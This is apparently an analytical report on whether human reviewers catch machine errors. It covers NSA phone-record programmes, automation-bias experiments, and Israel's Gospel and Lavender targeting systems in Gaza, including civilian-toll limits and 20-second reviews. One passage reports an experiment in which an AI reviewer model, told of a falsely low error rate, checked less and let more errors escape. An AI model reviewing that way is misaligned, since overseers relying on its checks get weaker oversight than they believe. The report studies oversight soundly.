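The NSA's bulk phone-record programme, which relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, was more restrained. Under court orders, it collected the records of nearly all calls handled by certain American phone companies and kept them for five years. The records did not include what people said, their names or where their phones were. Before an analyst could start a search from a number, one of 22 officials had to find a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that it was associated with a terrorist organisation.

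PCLOB had access to classified files and examined 12 cases that the intelligence agencies put forward as successes. It sorted them by what the records contributed, with some cases falling into more than one group. The records added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots in seven cases, showed that a foreign suspect or plot had no apparent American contacts in five, helped the FBI set priorities quickly in four, and arguably helped to identify an unknown suspect in one. The board found no case in which they directly contributed to discovering or disrupting a plot.

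The suspect in that case was Basaaly Moalin. In 2007 the NSA told the FBI about an indirect connection between a Somali number tied to the armed group al-Shabaab and a number in San Diego. The FBI traced the San Diego number to Moalin, whom it had stopped investigating years earlier for lack of information. In 2013 a court convicted him and three others of sending money to al-Shabaab. Chaining is meant to find indirect links like this one. But the number had already come up in other FBI investigations, so the board thought agents might have found him anyway.

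In the other well-known case, the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway, the records supplied a previously unknown phone number for a conspirator the FBI already knew about. The NSA had discovered the plot by monitoring the email of an al-Qaeda courier.

The government argued that intelligence tools work together, so nobody should expect any one of them to supply the decisive clue. The board agreed, but said a programme reaching nearly every American had to offer something that narrower methods could not. In cases without American contacts, it accepted that "peace of mind" had some value but doubted that this justified collecting everybody's records. Officials also compared the programme to fire insurance, which is worth having even if there has never been a fire. The board replied that the programme had given no warning of the subway plot, the attempted bombing of an airliner on Christmas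 Day, or the attempted bombing of Times Square.

Officials also cited Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the 11 September hijackers, who had phoned an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego in 2000. They argued that the programme would have revealed he was in the United States. The board answered that the NSA already knew the safe house's number and could have asked phone companies for records of calls to it. It said the main failure was that agencies had not shared what they knew about him.

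Brand dissented from the recommendation to close the programme without an adequate replacement. She thought the board gave too little weight to preventing attacks, and that the intrusion on privacy was small because analysts looked at only a tiny fraction of the records. Her disagreement was mostly about how to weigh a possible future benefit, so the 12 cases could not settle it. The cases are evidence against the idea that holding everyone's records makes contact chaining much more productive, but they are little evidence against contact chaining itself, since the FBI was following suspects' contacts by other means.

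In 2015 Congress replaced bulk collection with a narrower system under the USA Freedom Act. NSA's *UFA Civil Liberties and Privacy Report* explains that the FBI submits an application, that the standard of suspicion is the same as before, and that the results extend to two hops. This programme collected 19 million numbers in 2018.

When PCLOB reviewed the NSA's later phone-record programme in 2020, members of the board wrote that it had led to only 15 intelligence reports. The FBI told the board that only two of these had given it unique information. The government acknowledged that the programme had limited relative value, which the members blamed partly on changes in technology since the first phone-record programme. The NSA also had repeated problems with the accuracy of the data and with the rules on collecting it. The members credited the agency with considerable effort to fix these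 problems, but they recurred, and by 2020 the programme was dormant. Two other members noted in a separate statement in the same review that the programme had cost more than $100 million over three years. That is at least $6.6 million per intelligence report, or $50 million for each of the two that gave the FBI unique information.

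## Whether reviewers catch machine errors: the experiments

The FBI agents who received the NSA's tips had time to investigate them and drop the ones that led nowhere. A reviewer in a targeting cell may spend less than a minute on a check and may see mostly the machine's output. Researchers have put people in a similar position by giving them a machine's advice, making some of it wrong, and counting how often they accept the wrong advice. The reported rates run from about 4 percent to 80 percent. Much of that range comes from differences in the tasks and in the totals used to calculate the rates.

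### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

The West Point study by Kahn and colleagues is the experiment closest to military review. It reused a test that Horowitz and Kahn gave to 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022 and reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; published in a journal in 2024).

Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, a supposed teammate (either an AI or a human analyst) then recommended an answer, which was right or wrong at random. Participants could keep their own answer or change it.

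Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets, who took the test in May 2025, with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted errors only in the five easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to determine the answer. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the survey group.

Those percentages are shares of 516 trials for the cadets and 1,592 for the public, which is about how many easier rounds came with AI advice, right or wrong. Roughly half of those rounds came with correct advice, so they gave participants no wrong recommendation to follow. When the researchers modelled only the rounds with wrong advice, the predicted rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

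Even these figures understate how often wrong advice overturned a right answer, because some people had already made the same mistake as the machine. During practice, the cadets were right 77 percent of the time and the public 52 percent. If their first answers in the test were equally accurate, wrong advice overturned about 11 percent of the cadets' right answers and 35 percent of the public's. If their first answers were always right, the figures stay at about 8 and 18 percent.

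The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, and concludes that people discount good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. That conclusion is doubtful because the researchers counted advice as followed only if a person switched to match it. Someone who answered correctly at first and kept that answer after the AI agreed therefore seems to count as having rejected correct advice. For the public, the 718 supposed rejections would be about 90 percent of all rounds with correct advice. In most of those rounds the person had probably already agreed with the machine, so the 45 percent does not measure how often people refused a correction they needed.

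The gap in automation bias between cadets and the public is better supported, but its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI may explain it. In the full nine-country sample, the predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 percent for those with a little more, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. In the comparison with the cadets, however, neither AI background nor practice scores predicted automation bias. The cadets were also volunteers, mostly men, and took the test three years later than the public. They made only 20 automation bias errors, so their rate is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 4.4 to 12.1 percent.

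### Random advice about whom to kill

People deferred to the machine far more in a drone simulation that Holbrook, Holman and colleagues ran once with 135 students and once with 423 people online (*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, 2024). In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol on each marking the people there as enemies or civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried.

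A robot, either in the room or on a screen, then agreed or disagreed with each participant's first answer. Participants answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes, but they did not know that it agreed or disagreed at random.

When the robot disagreed, the students reversed their answer in 58.3 percent of cases, and their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 percent. The online participants reversed theirs in 67.3 percent of cases, and their accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 percent. Decisions about whether to fire changed at similar rates. When the robot agreed, almost nobody changed their answer.

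If a person is right 72 percent of the time in a two-way choice and a machine disagrees with them at random, the machine is wrong in 72 percent of the disagreements, so deferring to it usually replaces a right answer with a wrong one. A real system that was usually right would do less harm if people deferred to it equally often.

Participants were selective about when they deferred. Those who kept their answer had started out more confident than those who gave way, and people whose first answer was wrong were more likely to reverse it. Participants were also less willing to change their answer from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian. That caution might protect some people in a real targeting cell, where nomination software mostly flags people as targets.

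Holbrook and colleagues say the task was not meant to resemble real target identification, and participants did not have to be soldiers or analysts. Participants received no feedback, and the online group rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. That belief was false, but it made taking the robot's advice reasonable.

### Experts on their own work

Professional reviewers may be harder to mislead than students in a simulation. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Five of the nine recruited paid online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two tested experts on tasks outside their normal work. Three gave experts a task from their own job and found much weaker bias. All four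 studies that found no automation bias used experts on suitable tasks.

The groups add up to ten studies instead of nine, so at least one count is wrong. Ziadeh and Knoche infer that much of the bias in earlier research came from participants who had no reason to check the advice. They may be right, but the studies they compared also differed in other ways.

More recent evidence from pathology fits the pattern of weak but real bias. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. An answer counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25 percent, the level that one kind of genetic test requires. The AI improved performance on average, but in about 7 percent of the aided estimates, an expert who had been right alone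 was wrong after seeing a wrong estimate from the AI.

The 7 percent is a share of all aided estimates, including those where the AI was right, so the rate among estimates where the AI was wrong must be higher. But experts sometimes disagree with their own earlier readings, and no group repeated the task without the AI, so some of the 7 percent may be ordinary variation.

Radiologists did much worse in a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in *Radiology*. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. Experience with the task helped a good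 deal but was not enough protection against wrong suggestions.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, also tested experts in their own field. They showed education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as either a person's or an AI's. Only the label differed, so the design separates the effect of believing a machine produced the score from the difficulty of the marking. One of the researchers said in Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026) that whether human oversight works "tends to get assumed instead of being tested".

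### Why the rates differ

The highest rate of deference comes from ordinary reasoning puzzles. Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 people seven puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. The researchers let 238 of them consult a chatbot secretly set to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one. People without the chatbot solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0 percent when it was set to be right and 31.5 percent when it was set to be wrong. Access to the chatbot raised their confidence by nearly 12 points on a 100-point scale, although about half of its answers were wrong.

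| Study | Participants | Rate of deference | What the rate is a share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets | 3.9% | Easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong |
| Kahn and colleagues | 702 members of the public | 9.0% | Easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 pathology experts | 7% | All estimates made with the AI |
| Holbrook and colleagues | 135 students | 58.3% | Rounds in which the robot disagreed |
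| Holbrook and colleagues | 423 people online | 67.3% | Rounds in which the robot disagreed |
| Shaw and Nave | 238 people with a chatbot | 79.8% | Puzzles where people consulted a chatbot that was wrong |

These rates would be closer together if every study used the same denominator. For example, participants consulted the chatbot on only 52.8 percent of the puzzles where it was wrong, so they followed wrong advice on about 42 percent of those puzzles. But real differences remain, and several features of the tasks help explain them.

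One difference between the experiments is whether people could still see the evidence when they checked the machine's answer. In the easier aircraft rounds, they could compare the wings and tail with a guide. In the drone simulation, the symbol that determined the correct answer had disappeared, so they could check the robot's answer only against an uncertain memory. Checking a detection in a satellite image resembles the aircraft task, while checking a person's score is closer to the simulation because no single record shows whether a man belongs to an armed group. The encouraging results from West Point therefore apply more to reviewing object detections than to reviewing target profiles.

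Another is what people know about the machine's reliability. Suppose a reviewer is right with probability *p* and a machine with probability *q*, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree over a two-way choice, the chance that the reviewer is right is

*p*(1 − *q*) / (*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*)

This is above one half only if *p* is greater than *q*. A reviewer who is right 72 percent of the time and disagrees with a machine that is right 80 percent of the time has a 39 percent chance of being right, and should usually defer to the machine. If the machine is right only half of the time, the chance rises to 72 percent, and the reviewer should usually keep their own answer. Holbrook's participants did not know *q*, and many of them overestimated it.

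In the aircraft test, participants read either that the adviser had been through "extensive testing and training" or that its testing was still under way. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often after the first description, while the matched public sample changed theirs almost equally often after either. The advice was right or wrong at random under both descriptions, so the description carried no information about accuracy, though Kahn and colleagues treat the cadets' response as a sign of well-judged trust. Test results improve a reviewer's decisions only if the results are sound, and few are public for software that scores people.

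People may not follow an AI's advice even when they know how reliable it is. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants knew that the AI's recommendations were 85 percent accurate. Making them worry about how they looked to others reduced their use of the advice by 4.5 percentage points, and the answers they gave instead were right only about a quarter of the time. This is clearer evidence of algorithm aversion than the 45 percent in the aircraft test. An officer who wants to look independent might do the same.

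Ziadeh and Knoche cite evidence that people rely more on a recommendation when they see it before forming a view. This may explain part of the high rate in the puzzles, where people could ask the chatbot before thinking. It cannot explain the gap between the aircraft test and the drone simulation, because both asked for a first answer before giving any advice. An analyst who starts from the top of a ranked list also sees the machine's recommendation before forming a view.

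*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested AI predictions with and without explanations written by a language model. The explanations increased reliance mainly when the AI was wrong, and overall accuracy barely changed. Fluent summaries of a target's file could have a similar effect.

Machine advice also seems to make people less willing to admit they don't know something. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice was wrong and people were rewarded for accuracy. The abstention rule in US vetting depends on such admissions.

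### Less time for each case

Commanders' critics expect hurried reviewers to rely more on the machine, and some of the best evidence from professionals comes from the pathology experiment, in which Rosbach and colleagues put a time limit on half of the images. Under the limit, experts were no more likely to abandon a right answer for a wrong one, but they relied more on the AI and made larger mistakes.

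The researchers described each final estimate as a weighted average,

*F* = (1 − *w*)*I* + *wA*

where *I* is the expert's estimate alone, *A* is the AI's estimate and *w* is the weight on the AI. The AI's estimate counted for nearly as much as the expert's own. The time limit increased its weight, but the expert's own estimate still counted for slightly more. Suppose an expert alone would say 20 percent and the AI wrongly says 40 percent. With a weight of 0.2 on the AI, the expert settles on 24 percent and stays on the right side of the 25 percent line. With a weight of 0.5, the answer is 30 percent, which is wrong.

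The finding that errors did not become more frequent under time pressure is weak. Twenty-eight experts made 560 aided estimates, so 7 percent is only about 40 cases, split between the timed and untimed images. A moderate increase could easily have gone unnoticed.

Other experiments also leave the size of the effect uncertain. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes a second test by Shaw and Nave, in which all 485 participants had the chatbot and half had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Shaw and Nave report that people still followed faulty answers under time pressure, and also in a third study where they were paid for performance and got feedback on each puzzle. In the nine-country aircraft test, people changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds both hid more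 of the aircraft and allowed less time.

Researchers disagree about how settled the evidence is that time pressure increases reliance on machines. *Offloading Score* (2026), which proposes a measure of reliance on AI, cites "robust evidence" that time pressure makes people use external tools more. Its experiment gave 40 people either one hour or four hours to build a web application, and assumed this effect in order to validate the measure. Rosbach and colleagues call the findings mixed and cite a 2022 study in which people relied less on automation when time was critical. On balance, shorter deadlines probably increase reliance in many tasks, and the harm then depends on how often the machine is wrong.

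Time pressure may also work by making it harder for reviewers to disagree with the machine than to agree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort. Many review screens also make disagreeing harder, because a reviewer can accept a detection with one click but may have to give a reason for rejecting it.

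In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an interview study of AI users, some participants deliberately checked unimportant work less, while others checked less without noticing at the time. One said, "When I am rushing, I am more mindless." A reviewer's assurance that a check was thorough is therefore limited evidence that it was.

### Rare errors and trusted machines

Reviewers may also miss errors because they have stopped expecting any. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe published an experiment in *Nature* in which trained observers searched images for a target. According to a blog post by Voss, the observers missed about 7 percent of targets when targets were common and 30 percent or more when they were rare. Warning the observers did not remove the effect.

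Those rates give a rough idea of what could happen to a list of nominations. At the middle threshold in the earlier invented example, 35 percent of the people flagged were not members of the armed group, or 350 in every 1,000. If reviewers missed 7 percent of these errors, about 25 would remain. At the high threshold, 8 percent were wrong, or 80 in every 1,000. If reviewers missed 30 percent of these, 24 would remain. The improvement in the machine's output would have made almost no difference to the number of wrong names left after review. Wolfe's observers were looking for objects, not reviewing a machine's advice, so this shows only that the effect could be large enough to matter.

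*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested the effect of expecting few errors separately from fatigue by having an AI model review financial drafts written by another AI model. The reviewer could look up the correct figures one line at a time, and checking a whole draft took nine lookups. When the prompt gave an error rate of 3 percent although the true rate was 30 percent, the reviewer made 7.2 fewer lookups per draft, and the rate at which errors escaped rose from zero to 22.5 percent. The reviewer corrected every wrong figure when it looked up the line that exposed it, so the extra escapes came entirely from checking less. A false belief about the error rate can therefore weaken a check, though how far this applies to people is uncertain.

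Business school professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon make a related argument about incentives, which Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises. In a simplified version, a reviewer spends effort worth *c* on each check and gains a reward *b* only by finding an error. If a share *r* of cases contain errors, checking is worthwhile only when *b* is greater than *c*/*r*. When the error rate falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, the reward needed to justify checking becomes ten times as large. Armies do not pay reviewers for each error they find, but an officer who has found nothing wrong in 100 folders has little to show for the effort.

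Trust in a machine that is usually right could also weaken review by persuading people that their own contrary judgment must be mistaken. The main evidence is Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review, which compares consistently accurate machines with variable ones. But the less accurate machines were also less predictable, and unpredictability may itself keep people alert.

The cadets' response to the tested adviser is clearer evidence that a reputation for reliability increases deference, because the advice was equally random. The mammography experiment fits this explanation because the ten correct suggestions at the start gave radiologists a reason to trust the later ones. But it had no comparison group without those correct suggestions, so they may have made no difference.

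A better machine can still improve the final decisions even if reviewers defer to it more. In the example with 1,000 names, the number of wrong nominations fell by a factor of about 4.4, so the final list would get worse only if the share of them that reviewers missed rose by more than that factor. The evidence supports only the claim that weaker checking cancels part of the gain. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, in which researchers describe their own study, warns that average gains from working with AI can hide rare but severe failures.

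### What nobody has tested

No published experiment seems to have followed reviewers through long shifts with real lives at stake. The cadets made ten identifications in a survey that took a median of 12 minutes, Holbrook's participants made 12, and each pathologist judged 20 images per session. The officer who told Bloomberg about signing off 80 targets an hour would reach 640 in eight hours. Fatigue and boredom would have much more time to build up over such a shift than in the experiments, which mostly capture how people behave at the beginning.

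The conditions missing from the experiments could make real reviewers better or worse at catching machine errors than the participants were. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation was not especially stressful, and people in danger may defer more to the machine. But an officer who will have to answer for a death may check more carefully than a student earning course credit, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accountability among the factors that appear to affect automation bias. Real reviewers can also phone another desk or ask for a new drone pass, which none of the participants could do.

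Experiments have also mostly tested one person judging one recommendation. In a command, a legal adviser sees a folder that an analyst has already accepted, and may trust the analyst's signature as well as the machine's score. If each person assumes that someone else has checked, several layers of review could catch few more errors than one layer would. Kahn and colleagues propose team experiments to study how an organisation's procedures affect errors. Their own test also could not measure how often people miss something because a machine failed to flag it.

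Nobody seems to have given trained analysts realistic files on people, with known answers, and varied the time allowed from a few seconds to an hour per file. Such a test would show where extra time stops helping, which matters more to a commander than whether haste does any harm. Its designers would also have to decide how much feedback to give, since the cadets learned after every practice round whether they were right, while a targeting officer may never find out who was killed.

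## Review of machine-made targets in Gaza

The war in Gaza, which began after Hamas and other armed groups attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, is the best-documented public case of people reviewing machine-made targets through weeks of real strikes. The evidence consists of the Israeli military's description of its own rules, a few public remarks by commanders, and testimony from mostly anonymous officers. No independent investigator has examined the systems or the target files.

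### How the Gospel and Lavender produce targets

The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other sites as targets. The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with Israeli intelligence systems for an investigation published in December 2024. They described the Gospel as software built on hundreds of predictive algorithms that search intercepted messages, satellite images and social media for tunnels, rockets and other targets. One algorithm searched thousands of satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas used to hide its digging when it buried rockets. A former officer said that such tools cut a week of work to 30 minutes. An analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer then adds it to the target bank, the military's store of targets ready for attack.

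The 2026 study that argues such systems manufacture justifications for mass attack includes interviews with Israeli reserve officers. One said that the Gospel gives analysts a queue of targets ordered by how probable and important each one is. Analysts would normally not investigate a target that scored below 80 percent, but they could lower that threshold in wartime.

+972 Magazine's *'A mass assassination factory'* quotes Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, as saying that the military had at times created only 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the machine produced 100 a day during the war of May 2021. The second rate is 730 times the first, but Kochavi was probably comparing a quiet year with a war, when militants are less careful and more staff look for them. The article also reports that Israel attacked 3,400 targets in 22 days in 2008 and at least 5,266 in 51 days in 2014, and it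 could hardly have found so many by adding only 50 a year.

The rate of attack rose much less. Israel struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the 2023 war, or 429 a day, a little under three times the daily rate in 2008. The bigger change was in how long the military could sustain its strikes. Intelligence officers from earlier wars said that 100 to 200 strikes a day had used up the valuable targets within ten days to three weeks. In 2023 the supply of targets ran low again, and two people told the Post that the Gospel quickly supplied hundreds more.

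Lavender scores people. The Post's sources said the military developed it in 2020, and that a person's score could rise if they were in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changed phones or addresses, or appeared in Hamas files. Most of what the public knows about its use comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the Hebrew site Local Call based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training examples of Hamas operatives included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. A model trained on those examples will give higher scores to other people who communicate like civil servants.

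Four of the sources said Lavender marked some 37,000 people as suspected militants. A senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., said this was the peak and that the number changed all the time with the threshold. When officers defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the list filled with police and civil defence workers.

### What the officers described

In earlier wars, before the army killed a man at home, an officer had to cross-check the evidence that the man was a senior member of Hamas's military wing, find his address and establish when he was there. Officers could manage this for a few dozen commanders. Officers told +972 Magazine that after 7 October the army allowed attacks on operatives of every rank in their homes and relied on Lavender to identify the junior ones.

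About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and judged 90 percent of the selections correct. The army then let officers adopt the list for junior militants without examining the underlying intelligence. The only remaining identity check was whether the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. B. listened for a male voice, spent about 20 seconds on each target and did dozens a day. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

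If the staff checked 300 people, the true precision was probably between 86 and 93 percent, so a list of 37,000 would contain about 2,600 to 5,100 wrong names. But the estimate applies only to the threshold used for the sample. B. said that superiors kept demanding more targets, so on days without enough, officers attacked at a lower threshold, where precision is worse.

It is also unclear what the staff counted as correct. The magazine describes the result in one place as 90 percent accuracy in identifying "affiliation with Hamas", and in another as 10 percent of the targets not belonging to Hamas's military wing. A civil defence worker employed by the Hamas government might count as affiliated with Hamas but would not belong to its military wing.

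Checking for a male voice could catch an error only if the target was a woman. It would not catch the mistake that B. said was most common, in which a militant had given his phone to his son, his older brother or some other man.

Some of the officers defended the system. One thought a senior commander was worth an intelligence officer's time but a junior militant was not, and he accepted that some strikes would kill the wrong people as a result. B. trusted the statistics more than he trusted a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. "The machine did it coldly," he said. "And that made it easier."

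### The Israeli military's reply

In a statement to the Guardian, the IDF denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It called Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and said it was not a list of confirmed operatives whom the military may attack. Its directives require analysts to examine targets independently and verify that they meet the definitions in international law and the IDF's additional restrictions. Staff must also weigh the expected military advantage against the expected harm to civilians for each individual strike, not by category.

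The IDF added that Hamas deliberately places its fighters and weapons among civilians. The IDF said its policy on who is a lawful target had not changed during the war and that most of the munitions it used were precision-guided. It rejected "outright" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

The IDF's denial that any system predicts who is a militant is hard to reconcile with other evidence. Colonel Yoav of Unit 8200 said in his 2023 lecture that his unit ranked people by their resemblance to known militants and set a threshold. Three people told the Post that Lavender gives each person a score. Ynetnews' *How IDF's Unit 8200 leverages AI to enhance targeted strikes, locate hostages* says the New York Times reported in 2025, after interviewing nine Israeli and American security officials, that Israel had used AI to create lists of potential airstrike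 targets. The descriptions of Lavender as a database and as a scoring system partly overlap, since a database can hold a score beside each name. The IDF's longer account, last updated in October 2026, does not mention scores or thresholds.

The dispute over review is narrower. Elliott points out that the IDF did not explicitly deny that analysts took 20 seconds.

### How much time proper review would have taken

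Yossi Sariel, who commanded Unit 8200 from 2021, wrote in a book that people are a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving new targets. In a passage that +972 Magazine quotes, he argued that no number of staff could produce enough targets per day during a war.

The table gives the staff time needed to review 37,000 people. The 20-second figure comes from B., and three minutes and five hours are the shortest and longest vetting times that the Post reported. Half an hour is an assumed time for reading a file with some care. The last column is based on an assumed 100 reviewers working 12-hour shifts. One hundred is a third of the roughly 300 soldiers who, according to the Post, staffed the target centre early in the war.

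| Time per person | Staff hours for 37,000 people | Time for 100 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 | 2 hours |
| 3 minutes | 1,850 | 1.5 days |
| 30 minutes | 18,500 | 15 days |
| 5 hours | 185,000 | 154 days |

The army clearly could not have spent five hours reviewing each person on the whole list, but it needed to review only the people it was about to attack. Spending half an hour on each of the 15,000 targets that Israel struck in the first 35 days, including those that had nothing to do with Lavender, would have taken 214 hours a day, or 18 people working 12-hour shifts. At five hours each, it would have taken 179 people.

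This estimate leaves out the wait for a second source to reply, during which a militant may move. It also assumes that the reviewers were competent, although the Post reports that Unit 8200 had cut its Arabic specialists to make room for engineers. Still, half an hour per target looks achievable for a force of this size. B.'s account supports this, because 100 checks of 20 seconds take only 33 minutes. The rule that he only had to confirm the target's sex explains the short checks better than the length of his queue does.

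Demand for targets also affected decisions that had no formal review. One officer told +972 Magazine that when the number of attacks fell, he decided on his own to add about 1,200 people to a system that tracked when they came home. Reviewing each of them for half an hour would have taken 600 hours.

### Required review and actual review

The Post's account lies between the IDF's and +972 Magazine's. Its sources said that before the war, analysts needed at least two independent sources for any target, and that a senior officer and a military lawyer had to approve it. For Lavender, the military required two pieces of intelligence from human sources, but cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said that some poorly trained troops in the Gaza division attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions. Another person said that at certain times the only corroboration required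 was that the target was male.

| Stage | What the IDF says it requires | What officers described |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying a person | An analyst independently examines the evidence, and Lavender alone is never enough | One human source instead of two, sometimes only a check that the target was male, sometimes nothing |
| Approving the identification | An authorised intelligence officer approves each target | General permission to adopt Lavender's list of junior militants |
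| Estimating civilian harm | Staff assess each strike individually | A fixed limit for each rank of militant |
| Checking afterwards | The IDF examines exceptional incidents | No damage assessment for junior militants |

Cox, the former military lawyer who disputed Elliott's article, objected to relying on unnamed sources, who may be biased or poorly informed. The Post explains that its source stayed anonymous because Israeli law makes it a crime to describe military technology without permission. Several officers who described the weak checks also defended them, so hostility to the army does not easily explain their accounts. But the two outlets may have interviewed some of the same people, in which case the Post's confirmation is weaker evidence than it seems.

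The officers also disagree about timing. According to +972 Magazine's sources, the army gave general permission to use Lavender's list about two weeks into the war. But one source, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two and then stopped, mainly to save bombs. Another said the tracking systems did not include everyone Lavender had marked until a few weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza. If E. is right, the 20-second check applied to far fewer strikes than the magazine's account suggests.

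These conflicting accounts lend some support to Kahn and colleagues, who doubt that operators had only seconds to decide and think the confidence levels commanders accepted explain the outcome. The 20-second figure comes from one officer and concerns junior militants, so it would be wrong to say that Israeli reviewers in general spent 20 seconds on a target. The Post heard of vetting that took between three minutes and five hours. B.'s remark about attacking at a lower threshold also fits Kahn and colleagues' explanation.

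But confidence levels cannot be the whole explanation, because a commander who accepts a 10 percent error rate in the machine's list can still have reviewers remove some of the errors. According to the officers, the army used the 90 percent result as a reason to stop looking for errors. Commanders made that decision too, so it fits Sylvia and Omand's broader view that people set the wrong rules. Some of the military's critics agree. In +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch said of how the army used these systems, "those are human decisions."

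Other testimony describes reviewers who caught errors. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF, says lawyers and commanders sometimes reject the machine's proposals and send them back. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that officers had corrected a system that wrongly identified a list of high school students as potential militants, an error that could have marked about 1,000 teenagers as targets. In another case, officers found only by chance that a faulty machine translation had made an intercepted call look incriminating.

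The reserve officers interviewed for the 2026 study also described real checks. One said the Gospel's software rejects any target without two independent sources, whatever the user wants. This is consistent with the Post's report, which described the relaxed rule for Lavender. Another officer said analysts had to explain each target to a more senior colleague who offered innocent explanations, though he admitted that a tired analyst sometimes approved a target without making the effort. A third said he had run a live comparison in which the AI was right more often than intelligence officers, but the study gives no figures from it.

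A developer in the same study explained how his team overcame analysts' distrust of AI. Analysts trusted a target if they saw that a respected colleague, whom he called Sharon, had already looked at it, but they started again from the beginning if they thought it came from the model alone. Seeing Sharon's name sped up the process by removing a second, independent check, so a target approved by two people might have been checked by only one.

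Senior commanders were less able than analysts to notice errors. An analyst could click through to the information behind a prediction, but former officials told the Post that reports to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. An internal audit had found that some of the language software misunderstood important Arabic slang, but a commander could not tell which reports depended on it. The IDF did not reply when asked in 2025 how Unit 8200 keeps its models from worsening inaccuracies and biases, according to a Guardian report that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre excerpts.

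### What the permitted civilian toll contributed

Even perfect identity checks would not have stopped strikes that killed the families of real militants. Two of +972 Magazine's sources said the army permitted officers in the first weeks of the war to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, and sometimes more than 100 for a senior commander. Mimran told the Post the limit in 2014 had been one civilian for a high-level militant. General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in the American-led campaign against Islamic State, said his limit for a low-level commander was typically zero.

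One officer, A., gave the example of a house with one Hamas operative and ten civilians. If the army bombed 1,000 such houses and 100 of the targeted men were not militants, the strikes would kill 10,000 other people in the houses and the 100 misidentified men, or 10,100 civilians. Reviewers who caught every mistaken identity would prevent 100 strikes and save 1,100 of these civilians, about 11 percent. A limit of five civilians per strike would rule out all 1,000 strikes while the families were at home. B. said that this made attacks very difficult when the army did lower the limit to five.

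Identity review would matter more at a lower threshold. If 350 of the 1,000 men were not militants, catching every mistake would prevent about 37 percent of the civilian deaths, but the permitted toll would still account for most of the deaths.

The IDF insists that it assesses each strike individually, which may be compatible with such limits. Staff could estimate the number of people in each house and approve the strike whenever the estimate fell below the limit. They would then have estimated the harm of each strike individually but judged the military advantage by rank alone.

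The estimates could also be poor. A soldier told the Post that his unit had to estimate civilian casualties for a campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Analysts counted the phones connecting to a nearby tower to work out what share of a district's residents remained. The system showed green if a building's occupancy was 25 percent or less, and a commander could then decide whether to bomb it.

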